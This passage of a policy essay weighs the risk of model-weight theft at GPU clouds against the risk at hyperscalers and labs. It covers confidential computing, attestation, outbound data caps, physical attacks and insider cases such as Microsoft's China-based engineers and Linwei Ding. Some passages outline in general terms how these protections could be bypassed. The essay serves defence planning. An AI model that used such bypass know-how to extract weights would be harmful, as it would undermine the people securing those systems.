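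The lab would also have to accept longer breakdowns, because at SL5 RAND recommends never connecting an outside device to the isolated network, even to fix a critical failure. A provider that normally diagnoses faults remotely would have to diagnose them another way.

The locked area doesn't protect against tampering that happened before the machines were installed there. Thiergart and colleagues recommend that labs test a sample of AI chips before accepting them, and inspect critical hardware with X-rays and electrical tests. Testing a sample should show whether the security features work, but it is unlikely to find a few doctored chips. If ten chips in a cluster of 10,000 were doctored, a random sample of 100 would have about a 10% chance of including any of them. A lab worried about its provider could have the manufacturer deliver the machines directly to the lab's own staff.

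### How a key reaches a machine the lab doesn't trust

Confidential computing is meant to protect weights while a chip is using them, when ordinary encryption can't. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) sets out a design for running a finished model on someone else's machines. Pattern Labs is an AI security company. The process works roughly like this:

1. The lab encrypts the weights and copies only the encrypted file to the provider's storage. A separate key server holds the key.
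2. The provider's machine starts a small program in a trusted execution environment, a part of the hardware whose memory even the operating system can't read.
3. The hardware computes a fingerprint of the program and the software it started from, and signs a statement of the result. This is attestation. The statement includes a temporary public key that belongs to the program.
4. The key server checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the versions the lab has approved. If they match, it encrypts the key to the weights with the temporary public key and sends it back.
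5. Only the protected program can open that message. It decrypts the weights, runs the model and releases only the answers.

An administrator who copied everything else on the machine would get the encrypted weights but not the key. A security officer in Moscow or Shanghai who ordered the administrator to hand over the weights would get the same.

AI models run mainly on GPUs, so the protection has to extend to them. That became possible only in 2023, according to elsiejang1's *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*. In the safer design, the GPU decrypts the weights, and the rest of the machine only passes them along in encrypted form. In the other design, a protected program on the host's main processor decrypts the weights and re-encrypts them for the GPU, so an attacker who breaks into either chip's protected area can get them.

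Whether encryption keeps the weights from the provider depends largely on who runs the key server. A lab can use the provider's own key service, which is convenient but leaves the lab with only nominal control of the key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that the provider can reach such a server over the network and in person, and could use it to decrypt the weights. An attacker who took over the lab's administrator account could also decrypt them by editing the access policy.

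The lab could run the key server on its own premises, but it would then have to secure the connection and write code that checks attestations correctly, which is hard. It could also turn the server on only when a machine needs the key. At SL4, RAND wants the key generated inside the protected environment and stored only there. Some current systems give a protected program nowhere permanent to store a key, so the program would have to run without interruption to keep it.

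The protected program handles the weights unencrypted, so the lab also needs to know what code it contains. If the provider writes and builds the program alone, a foreign engineer could hide a change in it, and the altered program would still receive the key. The two companies can instead share the source code, build the program separately and check that the results are identical. This lets the lab use code from engineers it hasn't vetted, though its reviewers could still miss a well-disguised flaw. The lab must also withdraw approval from old versions, or an attacker could start one with a known weakness and the key server would send it the key.

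### What current chips don't protect against

In March 2026, Thiergart and colleagues judged that Nvidia's Blackwell chips fell short of what SL5 needs, because the chips' memory isolation and code checks depend on a trusted execution environment in the host's processor. This is a problem for a lab renting from a GPU cloud, because the provider usually chooses, installs and updates the host. If someone broke the processor's protection, the lab could no longer rely on the GPU's memory isolation and code checks.

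Thiergart and colleagues point to Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design in which the customer does not have to trust the host's processor. It is designed for Huawei chips, which an American lab could hardly buy, but it suggests that dependence on the host is an engineering choice that other chip makers could also change.

The other large gap is physical attack. Vendors exclude it from their threat models, the lists of attacks their products should withstand. Since 2025, academic researchers have shown that physical access to a server can be enough to defeat the isolation on leading commercial processors and undermine the attestation that depends on it. These were laboratory demonstrations, but a state attacker would have more money and time than a university team, and a GPU cloud's technicians already have physical access.

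Even the industry's own definition of success is a poor fit for SL5. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group that Pattern Labs and Anthropic quote, aims to make access by a machine's operator "not an economically or logically viable attack". A $20 million attack isn't economically viable against most company databases, but a state with a $1 billion budget could easily afford one if it badly wanted a frontier model.

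Thiergart and colleagues also say that current chips can't stop a compromised host from combining operations that are harmless individually into a sequence that leaks the weights. Chips could enforce an approved order of operations, or the lab could allow only larger blocks of code that it has checked as a whole. It isn't clear yet whether either works for everything a lab does with a model.

Training is harder to protect than answering queries. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cover only answering queries, and they leave out the links between GPUs. A lab trains a large model across thousands of chips that constantly exchange data. The SL5 draft would have the chips themselves encrypt all of that traffic.

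In 2024, RAND described a device that would hold the weights in a tamperproof enclosure and run or fine-tune the model, with no way to output the weights. RAND knew of no working example, but if such devices existed, the provider's foreign ties would matter much less for weight theft.

### Limiting how much data can leave

Because chips can fail, the SL5 draft also relies on a hardware device that caps the data leaving the Weight Enclave. Training and running the model happen inside the enclave, and other experiments run outside it.

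Suppose the weights take up 2 terabytes, which is 16 trillion bits. Copying them would take about 185 days over a link that carries 1 megabit (a million bits) per second, and about 27 minutes over a 10-gigabit link.

A thief may not need the whole file, though. RAND warns that a copy with each weight rounded to four bits still performs decently, and that a quarter of some models' weights might be enough to be dangerous. It recommends assuming that the useful part is at most a tenth of the full file. RAND also suggests a much tighter limit at SL4 than 1 megabit per second. It would allow 5% of the weights' size out per year, or about 25 kilobits per second for this model.

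| What the thief copies | Size | At 1 megabit per second | At 5% of the full size per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full weights, at 16 bits each | 2,000 GB | 185 days | 20 years |
| All the weights, rounded to four bits | 500 GB | 46 days | 5 years |
| A tenth of the full size, RAND's cautious assumption | 200 GB | 19 days | 2 years |

At 1 megabit per second, an attacker could get a useful copy in under three weeks, so that limit is too loose for a model of this size unless somebody notices the traffic. The 5% limit is probably tight enough, since a two-year-old model is usually out of date.

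But the 5% limit also restricts the lab's own work. At about four bytes per token, 25 kilobits per second carries roughly 800 tokens per second, shared by everyone using the model from outside the enclave. The 1-megabit link would carry about 31,000. Thiergart and colleagues suggest saving capacity by removing the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers or by summarising results before sending them out. They leave the right limit open and note that the method works only if the weights are much larger than the outputs the lab needs.

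Some of RAND's experts thought such limits incredibly useful and easy to live with, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. The arithmetic supports the first group's view that the limits are useful against theft, as long as all the data goes through the device.

### Who holds the limiting device

The cap does not limit data that leaves by another route. If the provider's technicians maintain the network equipment, one of them could replace the device that enforces the cap or connect something around it. An owner acting for a state could order this and present it as a routine upgrade.

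The lab should therefore own the device, install it with its own staff and keep it inside the locked area. RAND suggests limiting the data rate with low-capacity cables and handling outside connections with simple hardware that can't run arbitrary code. At SL5, it also recommends inspecting equipment about once a week for drill holes and replaced cables. Thiergart and colleagues want any cable carrying enclave traffic out of the secure area to run through protected, alarmed conduit, even if the traffic is encrypted.

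The provider still owns the building, including the space above the ceiling and below the floor. Its staff could help someone get into the room, and the guards might not arrive in time. The SL5 draft allows them five minutes, during which an unauthorised 10-gigabit link could carry 375 gigabytes, more than the 200 gigabytes in RAND's cautious case. The weights would be encrypted if the chips' protection held, but the cap is meant for cases where it fails. The lab could reduce this risk by having the machines shut down and erase their keys as soon as an alarm sounds.

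Customer-held keys and attestation protect well against a provider's remote administrators, wherever they live, but much less well against the people who control the building and can enter it. Physical custody is therefore the main weakness in the argument that technical safeguards can make up for a provider's foreign ties.

### Sabotage, loss of service and other remaining attacks

Some attacks would still work with every measure in place. A state that had altered a chip during manufacture could bypass the rest of the security, according to Thiergart and colleagues. A lab that bought the same chips for its own building would have the same flaw.

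Electronic equipment also gives off faint radio signals that can reveal information. A GPU cloud may rent the next hall to another customer, so Thiergart and colleagues call for racks that weaken these signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power. They leave open whether labs need shielding that strong.

An attacker could also steal the encrypted weights and wait. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that a later breach of the key server or an advance in code-breaking could make it possible to decrypt them. The delay would reduce the value of the theft, but a model that could help build weapons might still be dangerous years later.

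A limit on outbound data would not prevent sabotage, which doesn't require access to the weights. Thiergart argues that if China catches up with American labs, it will have less reason to steal their models and more reason to damage them. Covert sabotage that slowly degrades performance could waste a lab's computing power before anyone noticed. She thinks a lab sabotaged while AI systems were taking over AI research might never catch up. That is speculative, but a provider's owner would be well placed to cause such delays, for example by putting off repairs or running the cooling badly.

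A provider can also turn off the power, which does more damage under the strictest key rules. At SL5, RAND wants no way to recover a lost key, and a key held only in a running program's memory is lost when the machine stops. A state that could order the provider to cut the power might therefore make that site's copy of the weights permanently unreadable. The lab needs another copy, encrypted with a separate key, at a site the provider doesn't control.

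These risks depend on ownership and location even if the provider never has access to the weights. Blocking that access therefore makes the provider's foreign ties matter less for theft, but only partly helps with disruption.

### Whether anyone offers the full set

No GPU cloud can offer all of these protections at SL5, because the chips aren't available. Hyperscalers and labs with their own data centres face the same shortage. Newer chips may close some of the gaps, but Thiergart and colleagues say it is an open question whether suitable ones will arrive in time. They say that hardware security features take years to develop and that labs must approach chip makers while a chip is still being designed.

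Some of the components needed for protection below SL5 already exist. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say that Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer confidential computing products that provide some of the necessary guarantees. They don't survey GPU clouds, so a lab would have to ask each one which chips it has and whether it turns the protection on. It should ask about every site because, as elsiejang1 points out, the weights are only as safe as the least secure chip and data centre that hold them.

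A GPU cloud could more easily offer a locked area, which needs walls, guards and a contract rather than new chips. The lab could bring its own key server, repair staff and device for limiting outgoing data. A provider that builds whole clusters for single customers might agree to this. One that insisted on keeping remote access would be a poor choice regardless of who owned it.

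## The same exposure at hyperscalers and frontier labs

A lab that turns down a GPU cloud has to rent from a hyperscaler or build its own data centre, and the case for disqualification rests on the assumption that one of these would be safer. That assumption is often right about ownership, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft have no foreign parent company that a hostile state could command. It is much weaker for staff and overseas sites.

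### Microsoft's engineers in China

The US Defense Department requires people who handle its sensitive cloud data to be US citizens, US nationals or permanent residents. Microsoft, which sells cloud services to the department, has large operations in India, China and the European Union. In July 2025 the non-profit newsroom ProPublica revealed that Microsoft had got round the requirement for nearly a decade. Engineers in China helped to maintain the department's systems, while Americans with security clearances, known as digital escorts, entered the engineers' commands.

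An engineer in China would take a support request through an online ticket, and an escort in the US would pick up the same ticket. They met on a video call, and the engineer sent commands that the escort pasted into the federal cloud, often with little inspection. The systems held data at Impact Levels 4 and 5, the tiers just below classified, which include material that directly supports military operations.

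One contractor, Insight Global, had about 50 escorts, who handled hundreds of these exchanges with China-based staff every month. It advertised the job with pay starting at $18 an hour. Applicants needed a Secret clearance, but technical skills were only "highly preferred" or "nice to have". One escort told ProPublica, "We're trusting that what they're doing isn't malicious, but we really can't tell." Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on the system, agreed that an escort would have no idea whether a script with an innocent name did something harmful.

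Microsoft replied that its global workers had no direct access to customer data or systems. It said the escorts received specific training and that a Microsoft employee in the US reviewed requests through an internal process called Lockbox. A former vice president, Pradeep Nair, pointed to the audit logs and called the remaining risk minimal. Erickson thought the engineers could disrupt only a limited range of systems, and said escorted sessions were at least recorded and witnessed. ProPublica did not identify any attack by an escorted engineer, and it is hard to know whether one ever happened.

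The escort couldn't judge what the engineer was doing, so this nominal two-person control mostly protected against an engineer who openly tried to read passwords or customer files. The engineers also worked in China, where the police could visit them at any time. A GPU cloud that employs a Brazilian technician in Texas takes a much smaller risk.

Microsoft chose escorts largely because of cost. Indy Crowley, the manager who negotiated with federal officials, said the Defense Department had raised hiring US citizens to run the cloud directly. He considered this a nonstarter because the extra labour would have made the service too expensive for the government. He also argued that nobody could promise that only citizens had written the code in other suppliers' products, such as IBM's. That argument is fair for software, which a supplier can test before it ships, but weaker for commands on a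 live system, which take effect at once.

The department's officials say they didn't know about the arrangement. Microsoft says it disclosed the escorts, but the security plan it gave the department in 2025 doesn't mention its operations in China or any foreign engineers, according to ProPublica, which obtained a copy. Microsoft had also used China-based staff on the Government Community Cloud, a separate service for sensitive but unclassified work. Its users included parts of the Justice, Treasury and Commerce departments.

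A private AI lab has less power over Microsoft than the Pentagon does, and no citizenship rule protects its data. A hyperscaler's ordinary commercial service may therefore give foreign engineers more direct access than the escort system did. To find out, the lab has to ask who can log in and from where, then check the answer against the logs.

The number of people with access matters too. Suppose a GPU cloud has the 50 privileged staff from the earlier example, 15 of whom have riskier foreign ties, so that a state has a 7.7% chance of compromising at least one. Suppose a hyperscaler gives the same kind of access to 500 people, none of whom has such ties. If the state has a 0.1% chance of compromising each of them, its chance of compromising at least one is 39%. In this example, a lab that compared only the foreign ties of the two workforces would choose the more exposed host. The figure of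 500 is invented, and a well-run hyperscaler would let far fewer people near any one customer's machines.

American ownership doesn't keep out state hackers either. In 2023 Chinese hackers broke into Microsoft's cloud mailboxes and took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The federal Cyber Safety Review Board blamed security lapses at Microsoft. Its published report didn't mention the escorts, so the attack is evidence about Microsoft's general defences, not its foreign staff.

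### What the Pentagon changed

Microsoft stopped using China-based engineers on Defense Department systems within days of the July report, and said it was taking similar steps for the Government Community Cloud. ProPublica reported that Microsoft wouldn't say whether engineers in other foreign countries would replace them or whether it would keep the escorts.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that foreign engineers "from any country" should never maintain or access the department's systems. The rule his department issued in September 2025 was narrower, admitting staff from "non-adversarial countries" under supervision. According to ProPublica, escorts must now also be technically qualified in the system they supervise, and cloud companies must keep logs that identify the escort, the engineer, the engineer's country of origin, and the commands they ran.

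Even after a scandal over foreign engineers, the Pentagon distinguished hostile countries from others and tried to fix the supervision, which is evidence against a flat ban. But clearance rules presumably still keep foreign engineers out of its classified systems, which are a closer match for SL5.

In December 2025 Congress put a version of the ban into law, but published summaries differ on whom it covers. The House Armed Services Committee's *Innovation and Technology Legislative Summary* describes a ban on individuals "in covered nations", and Nextgov's *Defense authorization bill includes billions for cyber, intelligence matters* (2025) also describes it as covering people physically located in certain countries. GovWin IQ's *Cloud Computing Provisions in the FY 2026 NDAA* (2025), an analysis for government contractors, says it covers citizens of countries such as China and Russia, even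 when an American supervises them.

The two readings differ on a Chinese citizen who works for Microsoft in Seattle. The committee's wording would let him stay, and it carries more weight because the committee helped write the law. It also fits China's stronger hold over people on its own soil. A lab could copy that approach by refusing remote administration from any country whose government it fears, without asking about anyone's citizenship.

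The Pentagon also opened an investigation into whether Microsoft's China-based engineers had compromised national security, and ordered an outside audit of the escort programme. The department didn't respond when ProPublica asked about both in December 2025. The law requires Hegseth to brief Congress on security incidents and on how well the controls work, so lawmakers may know more than the public.

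### Services that foreign staff cannot touch

ProPublica asked Microsoft's competitors how they staff their federal work. Google said it had no escort programme and used trained people who meet the government's location, citizenship and clearance requirements to support its sensitive systems. Amazon said it doesn't use personnel in China on federal contracts, and Oracle said it uses no Chinese support for federal customers. Amazon's and Oracle's answers don't rule out engineers in other countries, while Google's seems to.

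If Google's statement is accurate, a multinational company can run a service that its foreign staff don't operate, and having foreign engineers elsewhere in the business is no reason to reject that service. However, these are companies' descriptions of themselves, and Microsoft's security plan shows how much a company can leave out. Google's statement also concerns support, so foreign engineers may still write the software that the cleared staff install. The lab would have to check that software like any other supplier's code.

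None of the companies in ProPublica's reporting is a GPU cloud, so it is unclear whether any GPU cloud runs a comparable service. Hyperscalers have an advantage because their government customers pay for separate staff and auditors examine the result. A GPU cloud would have to build the same arrangement from scratch.

A GPU cloud might find the job easier than Microsoft did, because a general-purpose government cloud offers many products, and each needs its own specialists. A cluster that runs one lab's models needs people who know the chips, the network, the storage and the building, and the lab can take over some of that work. A provider that wanted the contract could hire a separate team for one site, give it separate accounts and tools, and let the lab inspect how the site is separated from the rest of the company. Even if the provider promises to do this later, the lab should keep its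 best weights elsewhere until the team is in place.

### Who works at the labs

Changing the cloud host does not reduce a lab's exposure through its own employees, some of whom have far better access to the weights than a data hall technician. According to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, cited by Just Security, roughly 70% of leading US-based AI researchers were foreign-born or foreign-educated as of July 2023.

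A newer count by MacroPolo, which tracks where AI researchers study and work, covers a slightly different group. It found that 38% of researchers who published at NeurIPS 2024 and other leading AI conferences had taken their first degree in China, up from 29% five years earlier. The count includes people working in China and elsewhere, so it doesn't give the Chinese share of any American lab.

The Institute for Progress' *Strengthening America's AI Workforce* (2025) cites a finding that 66% of the 50 "most promising" American AI start-ups on a 2019 Forbes list had an immigrant founder, most often from India or Israel. A rule that disqualified a GPU cloud because its founder was born abroad would also disqualify many of its customers.

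These figures overstate the exposure in some ways. "Foreign-born" includes people who moved to America as small children and have been citizens for decades, and "foreign-educated" could include an American with a degree from Oxford. Most researchers from abroad have no tie to a hostile state. Company-level figures aren't public, so nobody outside a lab can say how many of the people who can copy its weights are foreign citizens.

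Thiergart, drawing on her own dealings with the companies, described an extremely high proportion of non-citizen technical staff, perhaps including people in critical jobs whom the labs couldn't replace. Her point about replacement matters more than her guess that about 70% of xAI's technical staff might be East Asian, which is an informal impression about ethnicity. She also considers US clearances too slow for the industry, so a lab couldn't solve the problem by having the government clear all its staff.

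Labs also have the other two kinds of tie, or can easily acquire them. If OpenAI ran a model in the UAE, the local police could reach it as easily as a model on a foreign-owned cloud there. A lab that had sold a foreign state fund a large stake with a board seat would have little basis for objecting to a GPU cloud that had done the same.

### What Linwei Ding took from Google

Google is both a hyperscaler and a frontier lab, so a theft by one of its engineers is relevant to both alternatives. Linwei Ding, a Chinese national, moved to the US in 2010, joined Google in 2019 and became a permanent resident in 2021, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. Between about May 2022 and April 2023, he copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential information to his personal Google Cloud account. According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*,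 the pages covered Google's own AI chips, its GPU systems, a custom network card, and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer. The charges concerned this infrastructure, not model weights.

In June 2022 Ding was discussing a job as chief technology officer of a start-up in China. By early 2023 he was founding his own company there, and he told potential investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. Prosecutors alleged that while he was in China promoting the company, an intern used his Google badge to make it look as though he was in the office, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. He downloaded the files to his own computer in December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned.

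A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions in August. He found too little evidence that Ding had known or intended, while he was copying the files, that this would benefit the Chinese government. Ding did not apply to a government talent programme in Shanghai until late 2023, when he wrote in his application of helping China to match international computing capabilities.

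So the case is strong evidence that an insider can take secrets out of one of the industry's best-defended companies, but much weaker evidence that a state sent him. In October 2026 the State Department imposed sanctions on five Chinese companies connected with Ding, and the Justice Department is appealing the loss of the espionage counts, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). China's commerce ministry objected to the sanctions and said the country's AI achievements have nothing to do with stolen trade secrets.

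Whether a nationality rule would have covered Ding depends on its wording. The table shows how several rules would have applied to his immigration status in May 2022, when he began copying files.

| Rule | Would it have kept him out? |
|---|---|
| US citizens only | Yes |
| No foreign nationals | Yes |
| The Defense Department's rule for sensitive cloud data | No, because it admits permanent residents |
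| US export controls on foreign persons | No, because permanent residents don't count as foreign persons |
| No access from inside China | No, because he worked in the US |
| A check on business ties with China | Probably not in May, but perhaps within weeks if it had picked up the job talks |

Only the two broadest rules would have stopped him at the start, and they would also have excluded a large part of Google's research staff. Limits on copying would have been less disruptive. Moving confidential files to a personal account for most of a year should trigger an alert, regardless of the engineer's nationality.

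Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison, above the standard range of zero to six months. A foreign intelligence service could offer a recruit enough money to make that sentence seem tolerable. Labs and hosts therefore can't count on the courts to deter insiders, and have to stop the copying itself.

Another case involves no foreign state. In August 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued Xuechen Li, one of its first engineers, alleging that he had stolen secrets about its Grok models to take to OpenAI. Bloomberg Government's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025) reports that, according to the complaint, he admitted this in writing with a criminal lawyer present. xAI then sued OpenAI separately. In June 2026 Judge Rita Lin dismissed that suit because xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced Li to take anything, according to The Straits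 Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026). Lin thought xAI was presenting routine parts of hiring, such as questions about past projects, as evidence of a plot.

The dismissal doesn't settle whether xAI's allegations against Li are true. If they are, the buyer a lab has to worry about may be an American competitor, and a rule about foreign ties wouldn't cover that buyer.

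### The June 2026 order to Anthropic

On 12 June 2026, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the American lab Anthropic an export-control directive restricting access to two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, by the British defence think tank RUSI, quotes the directive as requiring Anthropic to suspend all access by "any foreign national", inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. Anthropic had launched Fable 5, a general-use version of its more restricted Mythos models, three days earlier. The restriction lasted 18 days.

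Lutnick said the models involved technologies essential to national security, and he also cited a disagreement over a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) that adversaries might have exploited. Anthropic couldn't screen its users by nationality, so it cut off all its customers worldwide as well as its foreign staff. After two weeks of negotiation, the Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic began to restore access.

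Just Security describes the letter as a licence requirement for "foreign persons", which would leave out permanent residents, but the phrase RUSI quotes, "any foreign national", would include them. On the broader reading, Anthropic would have had to lock out green-card holders on its staff who had lived in America for 20 years.

The episode supports only a limited point about GPU clouds, because the government didn't accuse any Anthropic employee of spying and the dispute concerned the use of the models, not the theft of their weights. A person can't copy a model's weights by typing questions into it. But the order applied a nationality test to the lab itself, and a lab that wanted such a test only for its cloud provider would have had no argument against the order. The resolution covered only those two models. The Commerce Department could send another lab a similar letter, and that order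 might well cover the staff of the lab's cloud provider too.

Anthropic's response also shows how a nationality rule can affect people it doesn't target, since an online service seldom knows its customers' citizenship. A GPU cloud would probably find the rule easier to apply than Anthropic did, because it would need to check a few dozen technicians instead of millions of users, and employers usually know their employees' citizenship.

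### How well the labs defend themselves

A lab should know its own security level before it rejects a host for falling short of SL4 or SL5. In May 2025 Thiergart estimated that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and moving solidly into SL3, with perhaps a few of the most advanced starting on SL4 and some labs much further behind. These are her own judgements, since no lab publishes its level, and they are well over a year old. Labs may have improved since then, and attackers probably have too.

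Gladstone AI, a US consultancy, was harsher in an April 2025 report. Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, reports its verdict that the leading labs are "the security equivalent of swiss cheese". Gladstone claimed that attacks costing less than $20,000 could paralyse a data centre, and that Chinese-made parts give attackers ways in that buyers can't avoid because China dominates the hardware supply chain. It also claimed that Chinese intelligence probably already has access to important secrets, including model weights.

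Arnold, a political scientist who wants military-style security for the riskiest models, repeats that last claim without giving evidence for it. Readers can't tell whether "probably" rests on secret information or on a general sense of how good Chinese spies are. The claims about cheap attacks and Chinese parts are easier to believe, because engineers can test them. Both apply to hyperscalers as well as GPU clouds, since they buy from much the same supply chain.

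Thiergart's estimate is milder than Gladstone's, but it leads to a similar comparison. A lab between SL2 and SL3 can't be sure of stopping one of its own disgruntled employees, so a state that wanted the lab's weights in 2025 would have had little need to buy a stake in its cloud provider or threaten a technician's family.

Some of what a state wants isn't in the data centre. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a model's methods exist in source code, messages and people's heads, and that a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of them. Even a perfectly secure host would do almost nothing to protect them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mainly recommend dividing the knowledge so that few people hold a complete secret. At the higher levels, they expect limits on remote work, travel and communication that researchers would notice every day.

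### Adding the host's risk to the lab's

Hyperscalers have used engineers in China, Google lost secrets to an insider, and the labs employ people from many countries. This is enough to reject a rule that bars only GPU clouds, but it doesn't show that any GPU cloud is safe. A lab that rents GPUs is exposed to its host's weaknesses as well as its own.

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that, while a model is worth stealing, a state has a 10% chance of getting the weights through the lab and an independent 5% chance of getting them through the host. The weights stay safe only if both routes fail, which has a probability of 0.90 × 0.95, or 85.5%, so the total risk of theft is 14.5%.

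| Change | Risk through the lab | Risk through the host | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10% | 5% | 14.5% |
| Move to a safer host | 10% | 2% | 11.8% |
| Find a perfect host | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| Halve the lab's own risk | 5% | 5% | 9.75% |
| Do both: safer host, halve the lab's risk | 5% | 2% | 6.9% |

Halving the lab's own risk does more than replacing the host with a perfect one only because the lab is the weaker of the two. With these host figures, halving the lab's risk and moving to the safer host help equally when the risk through the lab is about 6%. Below that, moving helps more. A lab that had cut its own risk to 2% would lower the total from 6.9% to 4.0% by moving, but only to 6.0% by halving its own risk again. Foreign ties at the host should therefore worry a well-defended lab more than a poorly defended one.

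The sum also assumes that the two routes are independent, but a state would choose between them. If it attacked only through the easiest route, the total in the first row would be 10%, and the safer host would make no difference until the lab improved its own security. The true total probably lies between that figure and the sum, because a state can try both routes but can't put its best people on both at once.

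However, changing hosts may take only one contract and some months of disruption, while halving a lab's own risk could mean changing how hundreds of researchers work. If a lab could really cut the risk from its host from 5% to 2% by switching, it should consider doing so even though the gain is smaller. But it would be hard to know that the new host's risk was 2%. The Pentagon had auditors, security plans and a citizenship rule, and it still didn't know who was maintaining its cloud.

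Those who favour a bar can fairly reply that a lab accepts the risk from a foreign researcher because it might not find anyone else who could do her work, while a technician who swaps power supplies is easier to replace. It is consistent to welcome the researcher and to insist that only people without ties to a hostile state enter the data hall. But this condition applies to a few dozen jobs. A GPU cloud could meet it by staffing one site differently, as Google says it does for the government, and its other engineers could stay where they are.

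The comparison does not help the case for a provider whose owner a hostile state can command. If the risk through the host were 30% instead of 5%, the total risk would be 37%, and the host would be the main source of it.
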